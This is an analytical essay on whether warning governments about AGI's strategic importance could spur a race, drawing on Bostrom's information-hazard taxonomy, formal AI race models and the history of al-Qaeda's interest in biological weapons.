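# Biosecurity's Information-Hazard Reasoning as a Model for Discretion about AGI

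## Information hazards and discretion about AGI

Biosecurity is the field that tries to prevent biological attacks and dangerous laboratory accidents, and its practitioners have long had to ask whether warning of a danger can attract people to it. An official who tells the public how easily someone could spread a disease is also telling anyone who wants to spread one. Some of the people who foresaw artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, faced the same question about governments. Should they have kept quiet about how much AGI might matter, given that governments might hurry to build it if they were told?

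Tomasik (2013) raised this worry early, in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. Tomasik thought governments had a decent chance of building AGI first and feared that an arms race between them would lead to more risk-taking. The essay's summary adds that popularising this line of thought may be unwise, because it could speed up the race. Whether to stay quiet is now partly a question about the past. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control (the prospect of AI systems that people can no longer direct), up from a handful in early 2023. This doesn't settle whether a longer silence would have gained useful time or wasted it.

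### Bostrom's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for this debate. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. (His 2009 draft has the same wording.) Because the information must be true, the definition excludes warnings that exaggerate how easy or deadly a weapon is, though these may interest an enemy just as much. Greater accuracy would fix an exaggerated warning but not one that is dangerous because it is accurate.

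Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information travels (data, idea, attention and signalling hazards) and by what harm it does (enemy hazards, for example). These classifications overlap, so a single briefing can be both an attention hazard and an enemy hazard.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is Bostrom's biological example. The closest equivalent in AI is a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights of a dangerous model and enough computers can run it.

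An idea can be hazardous without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of evolving antibiotic resistance by growing bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. An example in AI is the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, the idea alone, without a design, was enough to start them reasoning about a rival. In a passage that Tomasik quotes in the version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Chalmers reports their consensus that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, since prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

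An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or fact that is already public. Bostrom argues that if a country's defence debate dwells on viral attacks, an adversary searching for a weapon may conclude that viruses are the place to look. The AI counterpart would be a briefing that persuades defence officials to take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, although they already know the idea from films. This category fits AGI better than Bostrom's others do, because the basic idea of AGI was never secret and governments, on this view, lacked a reason to care about it.

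A signalling hazard arises when people reveal something about themselves, or seem to, by raising a subject. A microbiologist who keeps asking colleagues how terrorists might use a pathogen may come to look like an alarmist or a suspect. Bostrom's example is a topic that attracts crackpots. Serious academics avoid it to protect their reputations, so the ablest people neglect an important area. AGI was such a topic for years; *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) describes it as having been "a fringe area" before it entered public debate. An outside observer therefore cannot tell whether a researcher who said nothing about AGI to a minister in 2012 feared starting a race or looking like a crank.

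An enemy hazard is the risk that information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger. For example, a hostile state's spies might obtain a defence laboratory's research on how a pathogen could get past a vaccine. In AI, a country that hears another country's laboratory has reached a milestone learns that the goal is attainable and roughly how far behind it is.

Bostrom argues that, because of enemy hazard, a country with a large military lead can harm itself by pushing further ahead. If it can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, developing new generations faster does not increase its lead, and both sides sooner get weapons that make war more destructive. Bostrom's examples are fission and fusion bombs, but a leading AI power that sped up after hearing a warning about AGI could end up in the same position. So a person might have reason to hesitate before warning even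 a friendly government.

AGI also poses a danger that has nothing to do with enemies. Bostrom has a separate category, development hazard, for harm that comes from progress itself, whoever makes it. Elsewhere in the paper, he calls the creation of AI with general reasoning powers beyond those of humans an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who favoured silence about AGI usually feared both that a rival would build it first and that somebody in a hurry would build a system nobody could control.

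Bostrom's stated aim is to catalogue the ways true information can do harm, not to give advice. He declines to say how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the many benefits of information, and writes that a considered view on policy would have to answer those questions first. If anything, his closing discussion leans against reflexive secrecy. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Where the danger lies in partial information, the answer may be to supply more. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Calling a warning about AGI an information hazard therefore means that it could do harm, but doesn't settle whether to give it.

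Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, offers a rough filter for deciding when to think seriously about whether sharing information could cause harm, because worrying about this constantly would be "paralyzing and unnecessary". The filter considers how potent the information is and how rare it would be if this particular person said nothing. The claim that AGI could reorder the balance of power between states scores high on potency but much lower on rarity, and it has become less rare with every year of public discussion.

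### What AGI means, and what a person might withhold about it

Definitions of AGI share a general idea but differ in how much capability they require. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, sets a higher standard, requiring a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found definitions based on benchmark scores poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work on its own over long periods, or meaningfully shape military outcomes. Their approach comes closest to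 what would worry a government. A defence ministry would have reason to worry about a system that designs better weapons than a rival's engineers, even if it could not write poetry as well as the best living poet.

Someone who knows a good deal about AGI could keep back three quite different things:

- technical methods, such as the weights of a model or the code that trained it;
- the claim that AGI is near;
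- the claim that AGI would give a state decisive power over other states.

Discretion about AGI here means choosing not to tell governments or the public how strategically important AGI could be, for fear of how they would respond. It mainly concerns claims about AGI's timing and power, which are separate from the technical methods that companies guard for ordinary commercial reasons. A person can talk freely about what AGI would mean while publishing nothing about methods, or do the reverse. Kokotajlo came to think that an earlier view of openness had been too simple because it didn't distinguish between these kinds of information. The essay's position is now that the public should know what the latest systems can do, but terrorists should not have the weights.

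The claim about timing matters because governments can indefinitely put off deciding whether to fund AGI if it is decades away, but not if it may arrive within a few years.

The claim about power is the more explosive of the two and the less certain. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, argues that whoever controls a superhuman AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning economic, political or military dominance, unless some other power is in place to prevent it. Specialists do not agree that this would happen. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If AGI would not give a state decisive power, then telling governments that it would is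 an exaggerated warning and not, strictly speaking, an information hazard, though it could still start a race.

In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), thought it would be difficult to warn governments that AGI is dangerous without also telling them it is powerful, because the danger comes from the power. A campaign to raise awareness of the risk might therefore persuade governments to enter the race sooner. For this reason, Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid publicising its risks to the general public, though with only 60% confidence that the advice suited short timelines better than long ones. Campos limited the advice to the period when governments know little about AGI, and thought that once they are discussing it, talking about accidents is probably a good strategy.

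Discretion comes in degrees. In a footnote on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explains why he published a long series on transformative AI despite being nervous about its message. He thought people could not do much helpful work on the problem without grasping that AI might be a huge deal, and soon. But he took precautions. He chose the title "most important century" partly because its time frame would be less exciting to the readers who worried him most. The series raised the danger of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) before it discussed how soon such AI might arrive. Karnofsky accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out. Tomasik had considered going further, suggesting that if open talk of an AI arms race proved too dangerous, people could encourage international cooperation on other grounds without explaining why.

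### The argument by analogy

Put as briefly as possible, the case for discretion that borrows from biosecurity runs as follows:

1. Public warnings about biological weapons drew terrorists to those weapons.
2. States would respond to warnings about AGI in the same way, by taking an interest in it or by taking one sooner.
3. That interest would do more harm than good.
4. So people who foresee AGI should not tell governments how much it matters.

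Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one can be nearly worthless for the next.

The historical evidence on whether warnings drew terrorists to biological weapons comes from what the groups wrote and did and from studies of how publicity affects attacks. The most important piece is a captured al-Qaeda memo whose author traced the group's interest to its enemies' expressions of concern. It is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings, because a group that noticed a weapon when its enemies kept talking about it might otherwise have come across it in a library a year later.

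The argument depends mostly on the step from terrorists to states, which the al-Qaeda papers cannot support. States employ scientists and intelligence services, and may not need anybody's warning. The relevant evidence is the history of state weapons programmes (who told the officials what, and whether it changed their decision) and the record of what governments have said and spent since AGI became a public subject. Even if the al-Qaeda story proved false, states might still respond to warnings about AGI by racing. Kokotajlo once believed that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. If that is right, step 2 fails because the warning adds nothing to an interest that states already have.

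If governments do take an interest in AGI, showing that their interest does net harm requires weighing a faster race against whatever they might do to make AGI safer. The evidence is thinnest on this question. Researchers can use race models, which apply game theory to rivals who trade safety for speed, to work out when more attention makes things worse. They can use the policy record to check whether governments that noticed AGI regulated it, subsidised it, or did both. Neither shows what would have happened if nobody had told those governments about AGI. Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, and that governments that recognised the problem might be able to impose moratoria on private work. But he also thought private developers might speed up if they saw governments taking an interest.

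Even if all of that favoured silence, the conclusion would also depend on the premise, usually unstated, that keeping quiet works. The natural evidence on whether it does is biosecurity's experience of withholding dangerous findings and the number of other people who are free to speak. Tomasik invoked the "unilateralist's curse", in which many well-meaning people can each release a piece of information alone, so the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. But Tomasik also doubted that anyone could contain the basic idea of super-powerful AI, which governments and filmgoers already had. After setting out the case for discretion, Tomasik had a gut feeling that talking about the race was "not too risky".

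## What theory says about warning an adversary

### The search argument

Bostrom's explanation of attention hazard starts from an adversary's search for a way to do great harm. The adversary has countless options, can look closely at only a few, and will waste time on most of those. A defender who publicly voices concern about a particular method does part of this search for the adversary.

A defender studies its own weaknesses and concludes that one kind of attack would be especially bad. It says so in public because budgets, laws and training exercises all need a stated reason. An enemy hears this and assumes that the defender knows its own weaknesses better than any outsider could. It then moves that kind of attack to the top of its list, even though it hasn't learned how to make anything.

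To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group could pursue any of a hundred weapons, only one of which it could make and use, and has the staff to investigate five a year. On average, it will take about ten years to reach the right one. If a defender's speeches narrow the list to ten, and the right one is among them, the average falls to about one year.

Bostrom infers from this that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A ministry that worried equally about every threat would not reveal its weak points, but it would also defend them poorly.

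Game theorists have studied a related problem, in which a defender's spending, rather than its speech, may reveal a weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who must decide how much to spend on protecting a site before a terrorist group decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how weak the site is. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if the group attacks it, but may also tell the group that the site is weak. Powell finds that if an extra dollar does no more good at a weak site than at a strong one, the defender generally does best to keep the weakness secret by spending the same amount however weak the site is. If the extra dollar does more good at the weak site, spending more there may be worth the risk of revealing the weakness.

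Visible concern can also deter attackers. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) models an attacker who can see how the defender has spread its resources. Strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely, so a defender can steer the attacker, and sometimes does best to leave a location undefended. A warning that leads to a large stockpile of vaccine might therefore send an enemy looking for some other weapon. If the warning leads only to more speeches, it has all the drawbacks Bostrom describes and protects nobody.

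### What an enemy can learn from silence

Keeping quiet about an idea to avoid narrowing an adversary's search can backfire. Bostrom argues that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it than before. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In a more serious case, Soviet physicists noticed that American work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals.

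In that case, the change gave the secret away. A Soviet reader would have learned nothing from journals that had never printed anything on fission. Powell's result has the same logic, since an attacker can infer nothing from a defender's spending if the defender spends the same amount in every case. This means that silence works best if it begins before the subject becomes sensitive. A researcher who has discussed AGI freely for ten years and then declines to answer questions about it may attract more interest than one who keeps giving the usual talk.

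### Why a leader might slow down

Bostrom extends the worry about a country's statements to the weapons it builds. A leading military power usually reasons that its discoveries will leak eventually, but that a steady stream of new ones will keep it a few steps ahead. Bostrom's reply about successive generations of weapons depends on the possibility that secrets leak faster when the country's lead is larger.

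There may also be a limit to how far a weapon can be improved. As the leader approaches that limit, it has little left to invent and everybody else catches up. Bostrom suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to this point as a weapon of deterrence. A leader who wants to stay in front for as long as possible would then advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead. Some weapons favour the weaker side from the start. The United States depends so heavily on electronics that effective electromagnetic pulse weapons would help its adversaries more than they helped it.

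How well this carries over to AI depends partly on how easily AI secrets can be stolen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games about a race to advanced AI. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games, and players who had neglected security often discovered the theft only near the end. Such games are evidence of what players think of trying, but only weak evidence of how often real spies would succeed. Still, if theft is at all easy, a warning that persuades a friendly government to fund AGI research may end up giving the results to a hostile one.

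The ceiling argument is harder to apply if advanced AI helps its owners build better AI, because a lead might then grow faster than secrets leak. In any case, Bostrom's advice is for a country that is sure of its lead, so it doesn't apply to a government that thinks its rival is equally advanced.

### A break-even condition

None of this shows how much good a warning would have to do to make up for the interest it creates. The arithmetic below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the tradeoff and is not a result from the literature.

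Let p be the chance that an adversary pursues a weapon without any warning, and let d be the amount that the warning adds to that chance. Let r be the risk from an attempt, meaning the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it would then do. Without the warning, the expected harm is p × r. With it, the chance of an attempt rises to p + d, but better defence cuts the risk from each attempt by some fraction c, so the expected harm is (p + d) × r × (1 − c). The warning pays if this is smaller than p × r. Dividing both sides by r leaves

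(p + d)(1 − c) < p

and rearranging gives

c > d / (p + d).

If an adversary has a 10% chance of pursuing the weapon unprompted and a warning adds 5 percentage points, the warning reduces expected harm only if better defence cuts the risk per attempt, r, by more than 0.05/0.15, or one third. A cut of only 20% would raise the expected harm from 0.10r to 0.12r. If the adversary already has a 90% chance of pursuing the weapon, the same 5-point increase requires a cut of only 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and a 20% cut would lower the expected harm from 0.90r to 0.76r. If the adversary has only a 1% chance of pursuing the weapon unprompted, the defence would have to remove more than 83% of the risk.

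So nearly everything depends on what the adversary would have done if nobody had said anything. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) reports a survey of 186 American homeland security officials, one of whom recognized this. The official said some colleagues are convinced that openness gives attackers ideas, as if no attacker could come up with them unaided.

The condition does not depend on r, the seriousness of the weapon. A deadlier weapon raises the stakes of the decision without changing which way it should go. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, make the same point about research: when it could do more harm, publishing it has larger consequences for security, whether good or bad.

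Shevlane and Dafoe also list questions to ask about each side, most of which translate into p, d or c. On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers could find the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, and whether they could use it. They conclude that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. On the defenders' side, they ask whether a good defence exists, how many more people will work on one after the disclosure, and how hard it is to spread. The answers tend to favour defenders in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. They are less favourable for some viruses, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders probably know about it already, and warning them is redundant.

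They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Instead, they would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their framework covers deliberate misuse but not what they call structural risks, such as military instability, so it doesn't settle whether to warn a government that might join a race.

Shapiro and Siegel conclude that releasing information about terrorism is often worthwhile when society can make better use of it than the terrorists can. Their example is American electricity substations, many of which rely on custom-built transformers that take months to replace. The power industry began to consider stockpiling spares seriously only after many articles had publicised this long-standing weakness. A private memo to the companies might not have worked, because they would have borne the cost of the spares but only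 part of the cost of a blackout. Publicity can raise c in the formula by embarrassing people into acting.

The formula's most serious omission is time. Suppose a state is certain to pursue AGI eventually, so that p is 1 and d is 0. Any improvement in defence, however tiny, then satisfies the condition. But suppose the warning also leads the state to start in five years instead of ten, and researchers need seven years to work out how to make such systems safe. The warning then does great harm without changing the chance of an attempt. Timing matters much more for states and AGI than for terrorists, because the people who favoured discretion about AGI mostly feared that governments would start sooner and hurry more.

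The formula leaves out other things too:

- A warned adversary may try harder, as well as being more likely to try.
- An adversary who needed a warning may be less able or less committed than one who did not, which would make the extra attempts less dangerous.
- The adversary might otherwise have done something worse.
- Defensive research can help attackers, for instance when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

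### When the rival decides how to respond

The formula treats d as a given number, whereas *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lets a rival choose its response. In the paper's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence lets defenders protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival laboratory may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and bring forward its next big investment.

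Ding's real-life example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding says public records are not enough to establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that such companies respond to news of progress in general, since OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough.

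In Ding's model, a warning helps defenders lower the risk of an accident, but it may also lead the rival to speed up, which raises the risk. The warning lowers the overall risk only if the defenders' reduction is larger than the increase from speeding up multiplied by the chance that the rival does so. In the worked example, defenders lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4, so a warning helps if the chance that the rival speeds up is below 75%.

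How often the rival speeds up depends on which laboratories choose to warn. Those with a valuable lead lose the most when the rival speeds up, so they warn less often, and the rival learns to read less into each warning. Rewarding laboratories for warning produces more warnings, but the rival also speeds up more often after each one. In Ding's example, with a moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.0244 percentage points. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.0767 percentage points.

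When Ding adds a confidential channel to the defenders in the moderate-reward case, the rival responds to only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as it does without the channel. The confidential channel does better in this case even though it reaches fewer defenders.

Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, then the warnings it chooses to give must reduce the risk. Otherwise it would not accept the drawbacks of giving them. This guarantee no longer holds when the person warning has something else to gain. In the case of AGI, a person who warns a minister may also win attention, funding or a job.

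### How knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the race model that people most often have in mind when they call information about AI hazardous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and switches on its AI. If its safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

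Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins; if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters a lot, so a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's.

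Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anything. A team that cuts safety slightly gains a slightly higher chance of winning, but it also makes disaster more likely if it wins, which it already has a one-in-two chance of doing. The two effects balance when both teams choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is 0.

When each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so weak teams take risks that strong ones don't need to take. The stronger team always wins, so a disaster usually requires both teams to be weak. With two teams, the probability of disaster is (e + 1)²/(3µ²) when µ is at least e + 1, which here gives 4/12, or one third.

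When everybody knows everything, the leader looks over its shoulder. It can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, and with e = 1 its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. For two teams, when µ is at least e, the risk is

1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²)

which comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. Public knowledge has raised the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%.

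Two races show where the difference comes from. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own, the stronger one feels secure, chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead, cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3. With private knowledge, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk. With public knowledge, the leader sees that nobody can catch it, takes every precaution and runs no risk. Public knowledge raises the risk in close races and lowers it in lopsided ones, and with these numbers it raises the risk on average.

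More information doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues state flatly in their abstract that information increases the risks, but they acknowledge in the text that their formulas give mixed results. The table gives the chance of disaster for four sets of numbers.

| Set-up | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
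| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When enmity is lower and skill matters less, as in the third row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is safest throughout. Armstrong and colleagues thought organisations were close to that state in 2013. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which routes led to it, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability.

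### When openness makes the race safer

A race in which the slightest lead guarantees victory is a peculiar one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model, with two states in place of the teams, but let luck play a part. If k is a state's performance (its capability minus its safety), the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

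e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With m = 1, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. With m = 6 it wins 65% of the time, and with m = 50 it wins 99%. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases, which they call unknown, private and public information. Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public information is more dangerous than private, as in the 2013 model. As decisiveness falls, private information becomes the more dangerous of the two, with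 the switch at about m = 6 for the values they plot.

The reversal happens because a small advantage no longer decides a close race when luck matters more. Two evenly matched states then gain little from dropping a precaution, so both quickly become more careful as m falls. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and these states change their behaviour more slowly. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the work, states that the result of Armstrong and colleagues holds only under high decisiveness. Whether decisiveness is high or low, a race in which no state knows anyone's capability, including its own, is at least as safe as one with private information.

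The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Lacking reliable information, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates how openness can do harm. The Soviet launch was public, the two countries were close in capability, and the United States rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases cannot test it. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so nobody can say whether secrecy or openness would be more dangerous in a race to AGI.

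They add one complication that seems likely to apply to AI. If the loser also runs dangerous tests along the way, its carelessness adds to the risk, and both sides take fewer precautions because each is only partly responsible for safety.

### Knowing that the prize is large

These race models are about what rivals know of one another's capabilities. Every player in them already knows that there is a race and what winning is worth. A warning that AGI could reorder world power gives a government a different kind of information, so *Racing to the Precipice* is not proof that such a warning is dangerous.

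The model's closest parameter to a warning is decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that raising it always increases the risk of disaster under unknown or private information, unless the risk is zero. Under public information, they find only that risk is higher when decisiveness is very high than when it is very low. They suggest that states probably believe a race is decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel sure about the main technical questions. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed greatly, and American spending on the project rose sharply. A claim that AGI is near and that how to build it is known could have a similar effect on a government.

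But decisiveness is about how surely a small lead wins the race, not about how much the winner gets. A claim that AGI would give its owner power over other states bears more directly on the cost of losing, which these models represent by enmity. The third and fourth rows of the table show what happens when e rises from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes. The risk goes up in every column, from 0% to 50% if nobody knows any capability. A warning might also bring in a competitor who would otherwise have stayed out. In the first two rows, a third team raises the risk in every column as well. (Armstrong and colleagues note that with private knowledge and a high enough µ, extra teams can lower it.)

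So far this favours discretion, but these models limit how much worse a disaster can be than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The harm from losing control can far exceed anything a state would gain by winning. States have more reason to race when the winner's advantage is larger or when they are more certain that superintelligence is possible. They have more reason to pause the worse they think losing control would be, and if they think it would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest whatever the other does.

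Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of prohibition the paper defends. The conclusion that a moratorium is becoming more plausible depends on the authors' reading of opinion polls and expert statements. The conditional result doesn't depend on that reading, and it is unsurprising, since a state that believes a race will probably kill its own citizens has an obvious reason not to race.

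*Against Racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, including the beliefs that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A warning that stresses AGI's power reinforces the first of these beliefs, and a warning that a rival has understood that power reinforces the second.

A warning's effect therefore depends on which belief it changes more. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an official persuaded mainly that AGI would win wars is more likely to favour a race, while one persuaded mainly that nobody could control it is more likely to favour a pause. Campos's difficulty was that the same briefing tends to persuade officials of both.

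## What terrorists' own records and publicity studies show

### The computers from Kabul

The best-known evidence that warnings can interest terrorists in a weapon was found by accident. In late 2001, Alan Cullison, who was covering the war in Afghanistan for the *Wall Street Journal*, paid $1,100 for two used computers to replace a smashed laptop. According to his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them.

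The files are probably genuine. *Al Qaeda PC appears to reveal secrets of terrorism campaign* (McCullagh, 2002) reposts the opening of the *Journal*'s first story about them. The story describes a letter requesting an interview with Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan commander fighting the Taliban, on behalf of a journalist named Karim Touzani. Two men posing as journalists killed Massoud on 9 September 2001, and one of them carried a passport in Touzani's name.

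Another file was a message that Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in a 2009 article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Zawahiri had read most of a book about germ and chemical weapons and was passing on what he thought important. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them "simply with easily available materials".

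He added that such weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and very difficult to defend against. He thought the quickest and cheapest way forward was to find a specialist. He attached a reading list of articles from *Science*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Journal of Immunology*, along with three books, and asked whether Atef knew anyone who could get them.

Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological arms control, suggests that al-Qaeda's pursuit of biological weapons may have been prompted by a 1973 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, produced by people who wanted to abolish such weapons. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) gives the fullest account of what al-Qaeda did next.

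### The programme that followed

Pita and Gunaratna say that Zawahiri and Atef started their programme in May 1999. It was code-named "Yogurt" and had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri was careful with money. In another file, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), he asks a subordinate to explain a $756 mobile phone bill when the man had reported only $300 in communication expenses. Leitenberg says that after several months Zawahiri considered the early weapons work "wasted effort and money".

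The first specialist Zawahiri found was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. Ahmed travelled to Europe in 1999, gathered information from scientific conferences and visited a secure laboratory, apparently in Britain. He knew the professional literature and how scientists order samples, but he was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. In letters to Zawahiri, he reported that he had failed to obtain either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or the vaccine to protect its handlers, and he complained about money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

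His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree from California State University in Sacramento. He came from Jemaah Islamiyah, a South-East Asian group allied with al-Qaeda. Sufaat spent some months of 2001 at a laboratory in Kandahar, until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and he stayed in detention until 2008.

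At a training camp near Kandahar, investigators found 11 books and 21 journal papers on germs and germ weapons, nearly all of the papers from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judges that half of the books were too general or historical to be much practical help. Al-Qaeda easily learned that such weapons existed and found material about them, but it lacked a dangerous strain and someone able and willing to work with it.

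Some sources dispute that al-Qaeda failed to get the strain. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. An American presidential commission also cited reports in 2005 that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax. But the commission acknowledged doubts about those reports, and one member told Leitenberg that people should be at least as sceptical of them as of the claims about Iraq's weapons. A harmless strain, used to vaccinate animals, was available in Kabul, which may explain some of the confusion. Failure seems more likely, because Ahmed reports it in his own letters, whereas the reports of success come from unpublished intelligence and from Sufaat's boasts to his superiors.

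### What one sentence can prove

Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he meant. The usual candidate is a television appearance by William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, on 16 November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

The evidence for the link to Cohen is weak. Leitenberg asserts it, but his endnote cites only a "personal communication" and a page of his earlier book. Pita and Gunaratna cite the same book for an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag turned up in Afghanistan. If the allegation is true, somebody there noticed the broadcast, but the photograph doesn't show when they noticed or what they did about it. Zawahiri's word was "repeatedly", which fits years of speeches and news stories better than a single programme.

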